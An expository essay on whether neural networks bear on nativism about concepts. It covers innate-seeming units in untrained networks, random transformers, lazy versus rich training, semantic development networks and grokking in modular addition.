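Minimal nativism holds that the child's learning mechanism strongly favours some grammars over others that fit the same sentences. Every learner that generalizes must have a bias of this kind, and empiricists accept this. Ramsey and Stich quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described the empiricist as "cheerfully up to his neck" in innate machinery for learning.

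Anti-empiricism adds that the biases go beyond anything an empiricist could allow. To argue for this, Chomsky imagined a competent scientist who gets the same sentences as the child and may use any scientific method, including a preference for simple theories, but may not learn the language herself. If she can't reliably find the right grammar, then no empiricist mechanism can. Ramsey and Stich give the example of someone who heard three funny stories but didn't like "the one about Max". In the correct grammar, "one" can stand for "story" or "funny story", but a rival grammar that is just as simple allows only "story". Few children are likely to hear anything that would decide between the two grammars, so the scientist couldn't reliably pick the correct one, although children learn it.

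Rationalism, the strongest of the three, holds that the child's mechanism contains constraints specific to language, such as information about features that all human grammars share. Ramsey and Stich thought that minimal nativism could survive any result from neural networks and that a version of anti-empiricism could survive any foreseeable one. They thought only rationalism could be refuted by an imaginable network, and pointed out that many successful networks would be compatible with rationalism too.

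The bias found by Mingard and colleagues supports only minimal nativism, because a preference for simplicity is one of the tools Chomsky allowed his scientist. Convolution is a little more specialized. It suits inputs such as pictures and recorded sound, in which neighbouring values are related and the same pattern can appear in different places. But it is not specific to faces or animals, so it falls well short of rationalism. Fodor's radical concept nativism is stronger than rationalism because it requires thousands of particular concepts, not just constraints on a subject.

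Designers can also supply structure through how they code the data. Ramsey and Stich describe PARSNIP, a network that generalized to 1,000 new sentences after training on sentences whose words were labeled by grammatical category, so it didn't have to discover that there are nouns and verbs. A network built by Jeffrey Elman formed separate classes for nouns and verbs from word order alone. Two networks with similar architectures can therefore start with very different amounts of structure.

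Laurence and Margolis apply a similar test to minds in *The Building Blocks of Thought*. They use the term "acquisition base" for the psychological structures that a mind starts with and that all its learning ultimately depends on. Rationalists and empiricists agree that there must be a base but disagree about what it contains. Laurence and Margolis argue that it is rich, and that many concepts are innate or come from specialized learning mechanisms. By this test, we can conclude little from a network's having learned something until we know what its base was.

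The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends what he calls moderate empiricism. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), he argues that a mind can start with general faculties such as attention, memory and imagination, so long as it gets its ideas from experience. Convolution is easily compatible with this view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead counts convolution as support for nativism. In a 2018 essay, he argued that successful game-playing systems relied heavily on built-in structure. His candidates for what is innate included the ability to recognize things regardless of their position, along with representations of objects and causes.

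Buckner and Marcus seem to disagree less about convolution than about whether AI also needs built-in representations of things like objects. Robert Long has written about how the dispute between nativists and empiricists carries over from human and animal minds to artificial ones. The answer may differ between the two. If a network learned from enormous amounts of data what a child learns with an innate head start, its success would show that the head start isn't necessary in principle, but not that children lack it.

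### Units that respond to number before training

A network with random weights might contain more than biases. Several groups have found individual units in untrained image networks that respond to a particular number of objects or to a particular kind of object, and some of these researchers describe the selectivity as innate.

The work on number began with a network trained to classify photographs. In 2019 Khaled Nasr and colleagues gave it pictures of 1 to 30 dots, in three styles that controlled for features such as the size and density of the dots. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activity varied significantly with the number of dots, but not with the style or with any interaction between the two. In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) were number-selective.

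Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test on the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8% of the units passed. They argued that a test must be faulty if it detects number sense in a network that has learned nothing. The original test had used only 336 pictures, seven for each combination of number and style. When Zhang and Wu used 20 per combination, the share of units that passed in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 to zero. The share in the untrained network also dropped rapidly.

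The definition of a number-selective unit probably accounts for much of the fall. To pass, a unit must show no significant effect of style, and a small sample can easily miss a real effect. With more pictures, the test detects that the unit also responds to dot size or density, and the unit fails. So the result counts against units that respond to number alone, but it doesn't show that the units carry no information about number. Units can still meet the definition with more pictures. When Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to report the number of dots, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

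Other researchers nevertheless went on to study the untrained units. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, made their "untrained" network by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their distribution, which training had shaped, so the network was not entirely untrained.

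*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* examined a network before any training, and again many units qualified as number-selective. But most of them preferred numbers near the ends of the range, and their responses varied more than those of units in the trained network. The preference for the ends suggests that these units' activity simply rises or falls as the number of dots increases. Such a unit is useful for estimating number, but it doesn't respond specifically to one number, so it is not much like a concept of seven.

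### Units that respond to faces before training

Baek and colleagues drew AlexNet's weights at random and measured how its units responded to grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to any other category. If no unit truly responded more to faces, at most about 43 would have passed the researchers' threshold by chance. Face units were scarce in the first two layers and more common in later ones, which suggests that several rounds of random filtering are needed to produce them.

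In further tests, these units responded more to faces from four new sets of pictures than to other objects, and less to scrambled faces than to intact ones. They still responded when the faces varied in size, position or angle. So this is better evidence than the first reports about number, and it would be wrong to dismiss it as a statistical accident.

In the sample that Baek and colleagues analysed in most detail, more units preferred horns (772) than faces (465). They also tested 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found selective units for 39 of them, including a garden flower called the gazania. Categories were more likely to have selective units if their pictures already clustered together in the untrained network's activity. The researchers suggest that this happens when objects have a simple and distinctive layout. If these units were innate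 concepts, it would be odd for a random network to have the concept of a gazania but lack concepts for most of the other categories.

A simpler explanation is that, among tens of thousands of different random filters, some happen to respond differently to faces than to other objects. Their responses therefore correlate with the presence of faces, but nothing in the untrained network uses them.

Baek and colleagues showed that the units are enough to detect faces, but they had to add a classifier and train it on labelled pictures. With the 465 face units as input, this classifier did almost as well as one that used all 43,264 units. It also detected faces from units that preferred other things. The labels supplied the information about which combination of activity went with faces, and the network had no such information. A property can therefore be decodable from a network's activity before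 the network uses it.

### Subnetworks inside random networks

Other research seems to find whole abilities, not just single units, in random networks. Zhong and Andreas (2024) report in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* that two groups found that a large random network contains smaller networks about as accurate as a fully trained one. The researchers isolate these subnetworks by deleting the other connections, without adjusting the remaining weights.

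Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues, one of the two groups, published their version in 2020. In the same year, Eran Malach and colleagues proved that for any target network with bounded weights, a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that does roughly the same thing. A nativist could use this result to argue that the trained network was there all along.

The threshold unit shows what is wrong with it. With starting weights of 0.3 and −0.8 and a bias of 0.1, the unit computes "not the second input". Without changing any of these numbers, an engineer can get other functions by deleting some of them:

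- Deleting the bias leaves "first but not second".
- Deleting the bias and the second weight leaves a copy of the first input.
- Deleting both weights leaves "always 1".
- Deleting all three numbers leaves "always 0".

There are 2³ = 8 ways to delete some, all or none of the three numbers, and they give five different functions. The random numbers don't single out the function that copies the first input from the other four. An engineer who wants that function has to know which numbers to delete, and that choice supplies the information.

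Choosing which of a large network's 100 million connections to keep can take up to 100 million bits of information, roughly 170 times Rule and Piantadosi's estimate for specifying *The Hobbit* letter by letter. Ramanujan and colleagues gave every connection a score, adjusted the scores by gradient descent on labelled pictures, and kept the connections with the highest scores. Deletion was therefore a form of training in which the data changed the scores instead of the weights.

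Malach's theorem weakens the nativist's position. If a large enough random network contains a subnetwork for every target network of a given size, it contains one that recognizes dogs, one that recognizes only left-facing dogs, and one that misclassifies every dog as a frog. The subnetwork for dogs exists before training in much the same sense as the weight setting that would compute XOR.

### Random transformers

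Zhong and Andreas kept all the connections in their networks and trained only the input and output layers. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's input layer turns each token, usually a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The middle layers process these lists, and the output layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Zhong and Andreas set the middle layers at random and never changed them. They reasoned that if such a network can do a task after training, the middle layers must already carry out the necessary computation, given a suitable way to code the inputs and outputs.

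They tried four tasks:

- **Modular addition** means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199.
- **Needle in a haystack** means finding a marker that appeared earlier in a list and reporting the value that followed it.
- **Decimal addition** means adding two ten-digit numbers digit by digit.
- **Parenthesis balancing** means judging whether every bracket in a sequence has a partner.

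The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network.

| Task | Random middle layers, width 1,024 | Random middle layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
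| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

This is the best evidence for the nativist so far, because the tasks require several steps of computation and the middle layers received no information from the data. The architecture also matters, since a fully trained LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, scored only 53% on decimal addition.

However, the trained input embeddings and output layer contribute more than they might seem to. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer and left the input embeddings random, accuracy was 0.4% on new modular sums, about what guessing would give, and 17.7% on the needle task. If the random middle layers had already contained the right features for these inputs, a trained output layer should have been able to read them off. Instead, training had to find input embeddings that steered the network's activity into a small region where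 the random layers happened to do something useful, which Zhong and Andreas call "subspace selection". In modular addition, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers around a circle, much as in fully trained networks. A circle is a natural way to represent addition that wraps around.

The bracket task is the nativist's strongest example. It has only four tokens, so training adjusts very few parameters, and training the output layer alone gave a score of 92.3%. But a random transformer of width 16 scored 87.3%, so much of the task may be easy to get right without properly tracking the brackets.

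Random middle layers were much less useful when the task depended on particular facts. In one test, the networks had to memorize a number arbitrarily assigned to each pair of numbers. The fully trained network got 80.5% right, compared with 4.5% for the one with random middle layers. The random network also stored only 0.41 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained one.

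Zhong and Andreas then trained both kinds of network on simple children's stories. The random transformer reached a loss of 2.64, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 7%. The fully trained networks reached 1.35, or about 26%. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. In one, a boy called Max decides to take care of "his tower and his tower".

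This pattern fits a built-in bias much better than a stock of built-in concepts. A wide random transformer supplies many different ways to combine and compare tokens, and some of them can serve for addition or for looking things up. But it doesn't supply anything that depends on how the world happens to be, as do the concepts that made Fodor's nativism so startling, such as CARBURETOR.

### Interpretable features in random language models

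Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features that people can recognize and name, so these might seem to offer more direct evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It compares the trained models with several random versions, including the models with their actual weights from before training and versions with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of similar size.

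Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features for each sparse autoencoder. They gave a separate language model examples of text that activated a feature and asked it to write an explanation of the feature. The language model then used the explanation to judge which marked words in other passages activated the feature. A high score means the explanation predicts the feature's activity well.

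In many of the comparisons, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew. Taken at face value, this would mean that a network with random weights contains about as many meaningful features as one trained on billions of words.

Another condition in the experiment suggests why that reading is wrong. Heap and colleagues took a trained model and replaced each word's embedding with fresh random noise every time the word occurred, so that no word had a consistent code. The scores fell almost to chance. In the random models, each word kept the same code wherever it appeared. A random network mixes these codes but doesn't erase them, so a sparse autoencoder can recover a feature that is active for "Tuesday" and hardly anything else. The explanation "the word Tuesday" then gets an excellent score because the feature tracks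 a word that was already in the text.

The researchers checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if features there responded to more general things than single words. In the random models, it tended to stay low, and the features did not become more complex from one layer to the next.

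Random networks may add some of this structure to what their inputs already contain. In smaller experiments, Heap and colleagues passed data through random networks and found that the outputs were often easier to describe with a few active features than the inputs had been. They left open which effect matters more in language models. Either effect can raise a random model's score without giving the model a concept of anything.

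Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every sparse autoencoder result from a trained model with results from a random model. They do not conclude that the autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Some earlier comparisons had favoured training. For example, sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from a network trained on chess games than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language here because a useful chess idea, such as a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once), doesn't correspond to a rare item in the input the way a rare word does.

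### Whether training builds on what was there

The nativist could also say that the face and number units are rough early versions of concepts and that training only refines them. This is a claim about development, so researchers can test it by tracking the units through training.

Baek and colleagues trained their random networks on three sets of photographs. One set had no recognizable faces, the second was the ordinary ImageNet collection, which contains plenty of faces but has no category for them, and the third added pictures labelled as faces. The face units became more selective with the third set and less selective with the other two.

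The face units in these networks got worse when the networks were trained on the ordinary collection, even though it included faces. The units improved only when distinguishing faces from other things reduced the error. This differs from triggering in Fodor's account, where exposure to the right stimulus is enough to make a concept available.

The number of face units fell in all three cases, from an average of about 427 per network to about 359 after training with labelled faces and 245 after training without faces. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens the strongly selective units and prunes the weakly selective ones. If so, training builds on some of the selectivity present at initialization, although the counts alone can't show that the face units found after training were also face units before it.

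For number, by contrast, the selective units present before training were not immature versions of the later ones in at least one network. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes this network, which was modelled on the brain's visual areas and a region involved in judging quantity. It too had number-selective units before learning. Training on number changed the units' preferences dramatically, and disabling units that had been number-selective at the start showed that they were not critical to the number representations that formed.

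*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* takes a middle position, arguing that representations of number can emerge from general learning in a network with simple built-in constraints, such as filters that pick out fine visual detail. These constraints help explain why number is easy to learn, but they don't include a representation of number.

Zhong and Andreas leave the same question open for transformers. The computations they found in random layers might develop gradually into those of fully trained models, or full training might work differently. Even gradual development would not show that the early versions were concepts, since on Shea's account learning can start from units that do not yet represent anything.

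## When training builds new features and when it only reweights old ones

In some randomly initialized networks, training hardly changes the starting features and only adjusts how much each one contributes to the output. In others, training changes the features themselves. Learning theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich, and the two correspond fairly well to the two sides of the dispute over Fodor's argument. An engineer can often switch a network from one to the other just by changing the size of its starting weights.

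### Why small changes leave the features fixed

Suppose that training changes each weight only slightly. Calculus then gives a good approximation to the trained network's output for an input x:

output(x) ≈ initial output(x) + g(x) · (change in weights)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output at initialization, which gives the rate at which the output for x changes with each weight. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in its weight and adds up the results.

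Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this the linearized model in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. The initial output and g(x) depend only on the input and the starting weights, so training can't alter them. It can only change the weights, and those changes act as coefficients in a weighted sum. A network with a million weights therefore has a million features before training starts, and training combines them. The approximation is generally close at the beginning of training, and training is lazy if the approximation stays close until the end.

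The vector g(x) includes the activations of all the units in the last hidden layer, because the output changes with each unit's outgoing weight at a rate equal to that unit's activation. It also includes entries for the earlier weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that these additional entries let lazy training use more than the random features of the last layer, but that it still works with a fixed set of features.

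The same gradients determine how a network generalizes. Multiplying g(x) by g(x′) entry by entry and adding the products measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this measure the neural tangent kernel. For the total z = wx + b in the one-unit classifier, g(x) is the pair (x, 1), so the kernel is xx′ + 1. It equals 2 for the inputs 1 and 1, and 1 for the inputs 0 and 1. With an error of 0.5 and a step size of 1, training on input 1 therefore raised z by 1 for that input and by 0.5 for input 0. That increase raised the output for input 0 from 0.5 to 0.62, although no training example contained that input.

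In that classifier the kernel never changes, because z is linear in w and b. In a layered network the gradient depends on the weights, so the kernel usually changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it changes less as the hidden layers get wider and stays constant in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, before the network receives any data, its architecture and initialization determine how each example will affect the output for every other input.

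*Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case that shows why width has this effect. Suppose a network has p hidden units, each with an incoming and an outgoing weight that start at 1 or −1. For an input of 1, the network multiplies each unit's two weights together, adds up the products, and divides the sum by √p to get its output. To raise the output by 1, training must raise the sum by √p, which it does by raising each product by 1/√p. This is 0.1 with 100 units but only 0.001 with a million, so in the larger network each weight has to move by only about 0.0005. The output of a very wide network can therefore change a lot although no single unit changes noticeably.

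Laziness has causes other than width. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough number, because tiny changes in the weights can then fit the data. Large starting weights often have the same effect. In one demonstration, a network with 20 hidden units was trained on data generated by a network with three. The larger network's units turned to match the three directions used by the smaller one when the starting weights were small, but barely moved when they were large. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, so performance on that data doesn't show whether any features have changed.

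### One hidden unit with two starting points

The smallest network that shows both kinds of training has one hidden unit. The hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight w, and the output unit multiplies the result by a weight a, so the output is a·w·x. Suppose that the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and that the loss is half the squared error. Each step then makes these changes:

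- a increases by step size × w × (1 − aw)
- w increases by step size × a × (1 − aw)

Each weight therefore changes at a speed that depends on the size of the other. Suppose that a starts at 0 and w at 10, and the step size is 0.01. The first step raises a by 0.01 × 10 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves w unchanged, because a was 0. The output is now 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is correct, so training ends after one step, and the hidden unit responds to the input exactly as it did before.

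Now suppose both weights start at 0.1. The output is 0.01, and the first step raises each weight by only about 0.001. The output reaches 0.5 after about 230 steps and 0.99 after about 460. Both weights end up at 1, so the hidden unit responds ten times as strongly as it did at the start.

| Start | End | Change in the hidden unit's response |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, w = 10 | a ≈ 0.1, w ≈ 10 | Almost none |
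| a = 0.1, w = 0.1 | a = 1, w = 1 | Ten times stronger |

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves this model exactly. If the steps are very small, a² − w² stays constant during training. It is −100 in the first row of the table, so w ends at about 10.0005. It is 0 in the second row, so the two weights stay equal.

With a single input, w can only grow or shrink, but with several inputs it is a list of weights whose direction determines what the hidden unit responds to. Suppose there are two independent inputs and the target is the value of the first. The hidden unit's weights start at 53° to the correct direction, so the unit initially responds more to the second input than to the first.

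If a starts at 0 and w has length 10, training quickly adjusts a to get the best output possible from w's existing direction. That output is 0.36 times the first input plus 0.48 times the second, which is still far from the target. The hidden unit then turns towards the first input, but this is roughly 10,000 times slower than the initial fitting, according to Kunin and colleagues' equations. In a wide network the unit might never need to turn, because training could combine hidden units that point in different directions.

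If a and the length of w both start at 0.1, the order is reversed, and the hidden unit comes to detect the relevant property before its response strengthens. The unit has already turned to within 21° of the correct direction when the product of a and the length of w reaches 5% of its final size.

When a is large and w is small, the hidden unit turns towards the first input almost at once, but the kernel barely changes because a contributes far more to it than w does. Theorists would call this training lazy, even though the hidden unit has come to respond to something different. A constant kernel means that examples affect one another in the same way throughout training, but it doesn't guarantee that the features stay the same.

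Researchers also disagree about whether features change in very wide networks. Jacot and colleagues noted that each hidden unit's activity barely changes, but that the changes are significant when taken together. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) goes further and argues that features can be defined so that they do evolve in the lazy regime. That may be right for patterns spread over a whole layer, but the paper agrees that each unit's activity stays at its starting value in the infinite-width limit.

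### What decides between lazy and rich training

Kunin and colleagues treat lazy and rich training as the ends of a spectrum, and several settings affect where a network falls on it. Small starting weights favour rich training, but only if the weights in different layers are similar in size. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) works out the whole course of training for two-layer networks of linear units, which output their weighted sums. It shows that the outcome depends on the overall size of the weights, their relative size across layers and the architecture. For networks with nonlinear units, Kunin and colleagues found that larger starting weights in the later layers can speed up rich training, because they make the earlier layers change faster. In their experiments, starting image networks this way made the early layers easier to interpret.

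Whether a very wide network learns features depends on how its starting weights and step size scale with width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a family of such scaling rules. Leaving out the rules under which training blows up or achieves nothing, they proved that each rule has one of two results at infinite width, in which either the features in the last hidden layer change or the network follows a fixed kernel. The usual settings lead to a fixed kernel in this limit, but real networks with those settings learn features because their width is finite.

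Yang and Hu illustrated the difference with Word2Vec, a method that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They compared two infinitely wide networks trained on the same text. The lists for American cities and states stayed essentially random in the fixed-kernel limit, but the cities separated from the states in the limit that allows features to change.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives much the same account, again naming initialization scale, learning rate (step size) and width. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that networks between the two extremes can generalize best on some tasks. A network can also change regime partway through training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) mentions several accounts that explain sudden generalization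 in modular addition as a delayed move from lazy to rich training.

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of ordinary image networks by forcing two standard architectures to train lazily on CIFAR10, the set of small photographs used in the random-label experiments. They checked that the hidden units were active for the same pictures after training as before.

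| Architecture | Lazy: new pictures | Ordinary: new pictures | Lazy: training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 61.7% | 89.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet | 56.7% | 91.0% | 55.0% |

These ordinary networks clearly weren't lazy. But the comparison exaggerates how much new features help, because the lazy networks couldn't fit their training pictures. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a numerical problem with the linearized model. They also cite a lazy network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, and a method based on fixed random features that reached 84.2%. A system can classify photographs fairly well without forming any new features, so good performance alone is weak evidence that it has formed some.

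### Four families with nothing in common

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland presented a clearer case of a new feature at the 2005 symposium. They used a network designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart, which *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2007) describes in detail. The network has one input unit for each of eight items, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and one for each kind of question, such as what the item can do. The output units stand for properties. Given "canary" and "can", the network must learn to activate "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Because each item has its own input unit, the input for a canary is no more similar to the input for a robin than to the input for a rose.

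The network has hidden layers between its input and output, and the first gives each item its own pattern of activity. The weights start small and random, so at first all eight patterns are nearly the same. Learning that canaries move therefore also makes the network more likely to answer that pines move, which it has to unlearn the next time it is asked about pines. But the four animals share several properties that the plants lack, so many small corrections push the animals' patterns the same way. Once these patterns have separated from the plants' patterns, what the network learns about canaries carries over to salmon but no longer to pines. This makes further learning easier, which separates the patterns more.

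Jesse Snedeker, the moderator, suggested that this was much like a prototype theory, in which the learner only gives different weights to a given set of features. According to the transcript in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, Rogers replied that a prototype stays the same whatever it is used for, whereas the network can treat items as similar for one purpose and different for another. For example, two telephones may look nothing alike and still be interchangeable for making a call.

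His other simulation is a better reply to her. Rogers and McClelland added three more families of eight items. Each family had its own input units for items and questions and its own output units for properties, but all four families used the same hidden layers. The pattern of similarities among items was also the same in every family. If one family had two closely related items that differed sharply from four others, so did the rest.

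After training, the network represented items according to their role in their family. An item in one family had a hidden pattern similar to its counterparts' patterns in the other three families, although the items shared no properties. The match was imperfect for finer distinctions. Rogers said the network could use these similarities to generalize, for example if it learned that all items with a certain role had the same name. He concluded that it had learned "a structure that doesn't reduce to its constituent properties".

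This is hard to describe as reweighting. No weighting of the input or output properties could make the counterparts similar, because they shared none. The similarity existed only in how the items in each family were related, and training turned it into a similarity between hidden patterns.

Rogers admitted that the result depends on "innate starting parameters", which he listed as the similarities that the inputs and outputs can register, the architecture, the learning mechanism, and starting representations that are alike for all items. A different architecture, with separate hidden layers for each family, would have prevented the effect. The requirement that items start out alike also fits the theory of rich training, because small starting weights make the initial patterns similar. With large starting weights and a wide enough hidden layer, each item would probably have started with its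 own random pattern and kept it. But none of these parameters specifies the roles, which come from the training data.

### Why strong distinctions come first

Rogers and McClelland's simulations showed that broad groups separate before narrow ones, but didn't prove that this has to happen. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) proved it for a simpler network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their network also predicts the properties of items through a hidden layer, but its units are linear. Such a network can't compute anything that a network without a hidden layer couldn't, so the hidden layer affects only how the network learns.

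Saxe and colleagues began with a table of which items have which properties. Singular value decomposition splits such a table into separate distinctions, each linking a contrast between items to a contrast between properties. Each distinction has a strength s, which measures how much of the table's pattern it accounts for.

For example, suppose a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.7, because it accounts for moving and roots as well as part of each item's own property. The distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1.

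If the starting weights are small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each distinction separately. Let a(t) be how much of a distinction the network has learned by time t, starting from a small value a₀. In suitable units of time,

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

This S-shaped curve rises slowly from a₀, then steeply, and levels off at s. A network with no hidden layer follows a different curve, which is steepest at the beginning. If that network starts from zero, the curve is s(1 − e^(−t)). The table compares the share of each distinction that the two networks have learned, for strengths of 4 and 1, with a₀ = 0.01.

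| Time | Hidden layer, strength 4 | Hidden layer, strength 1 | No hidden layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% | 39% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% | 63% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 97% | 98% |

At time 1, the network with a hidden layer has nearly learned the strong distinction and has hardly started learning the weak one. It takes a time of about (1/s) × ln(s/a₀) to get within a₀ of the final value for a distinction of strength s, which is 1.5 for a strength of 4 and 4.6 for a strength of 1. Without a hidden layer, the network would learn both distinctions at the same rate.

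The network with one hidden unit explains the shape of the curve. When a and w both started at 0.1, their product followed the column for strength 1 almost exactly, counting 100 steps as one unit of time. Growth was slow at first because each weight was small, which slowed the growth of the other. It sped up as both weights grew, then slowed again as the error approached zero.

In data with a hierarchy, such as living things, broader distinctions are stronger. Saxe and colleagues' network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, as Rogers and McClelland's network did. While it can tell animals from plants but not birds from fish, its prediction that salmon can fly gets stronger, and this is corrected later in training. Networks without a hidden layer never make this mistake. Saxe and colleagues compare it to some children's belief that worms have bones,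 which they can't have learned from looking at worms.

The theory also addresses a circularity that resembles Fodor's. A learner seems to need to know which properties matter before it can tell which items belong to a category, and which items belong before it can tell which properties matter. The network avoids this problem by learning both together, with progress on each improving the other. But it can learn a category only if the number of items in it, multiplied by the number of properties they share, is large enough. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with moderate noise, the network can easily learn a category of 40 items that share 40 properties, for which the product is 1,600. If the product were below about 1,265, the network wouldn't learn the category at all.

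The linear theory doesn't explain the result with four families. Its formula for the hidden layer implies that items with no shared inputs or outputs end up with unrelated patterns, at least if there are enough hidden units. Grouping by role must therefore depend on something the theory leaves out, such as nonlinear units or limited capacity in the hidden layers.

### Which kind of training fits Fodor's picture

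Lazy training fits Fodor's picture of learning quite well. The subject in his card-sorting experiment already has GREEN and CIRCLE, and she uses the evidence to work out which one matters. A lazily trained network likewise has a fixed stock of features, and the data determine how much each one counts. The network may end up with a new combination of features, but it had all the parts at the start, just as someone who assembles LIFT already has CAUSE, GO and UP.

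Even so, this is little help to a nativist about concepts, because the fixed features are whatever the random weights produce. A lazy network that learns to recognize dogs does so by adding up a huge number of features that have nothing in particular to do with dogs.

Rich training changes the features themselves, so there is no fixed stock to select from. The hidden unit that started at 53° to the correct direction came to respond to something different, determined by the data, rather than just gaining or losing influence. The same architecture has the same weight space whether its starting weights are large or small, so a nativist can say of both rich and lazy training that the final weights were possible all along. Expressive power in Fodor's 1975 sense is therefore too coarse a measure to distinguish a network that forms new features from one that doesn't.

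Whether training gave a particular network new features or only reweighted old ones is an empirical question, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Researchers can compare the kernel before and after training, or check whether hidden units still respond to the same inputs. The second test is more direct, because a hidden unit can come to respond to different inputs while the kernel stays almost constant.

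## What interpretability shows about features forming during training

Some researchers examine the internals of trained networks to see whether training has given them new features. The most complete case is a small network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how this network computes its answers and when the parts responsible formed during training.

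Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and taking the remainder after division by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. Each number has its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicates that 50 is closer to 51 than to 90. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

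### Adding by rotation

The trained network turns numbers into angles at several frequencies. The steps below use frequency 14, where each increase of 1 moves a number 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°, around a circle.

1. **Coding the inputs.** The input layer turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, where w = 2π × 14/113. This puts 50 at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°.
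2. **Adding the angles.** The middle of the network combines the two points using the standard trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the point at 398.2°, which is the same as 38.2°. For every possible answer c, the output layer then computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 for the right answer, 17, which also sits at 38.2°, and lower for every other number. At frequency 14 alone, the wrong answers 9 and 25 lie only 3.2° from the right one and score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

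*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as representing numbers by rotations and composing the rotations. There is good evidence that the network works this way. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing them with those formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The five frequencies take up ten directions in the hidden layer's activity, one for each sine and cosine. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only these ten, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

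### Why test accuracy jumps after the features have formed

The network soon got all its training pairs right, but it did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". From the outside, it looks as if the network suddenly understood addition.

Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track changes inside the network. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five final frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method improves. The excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

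| Passes through the data | What happened inside | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorized its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers faded away | Dropped suddenly |

The new features formed gradually over about 8,000 passes, while the test results barely changed. But both measures depend on the frequencies found in the finished network, so nobody could have used them to predict the jump.

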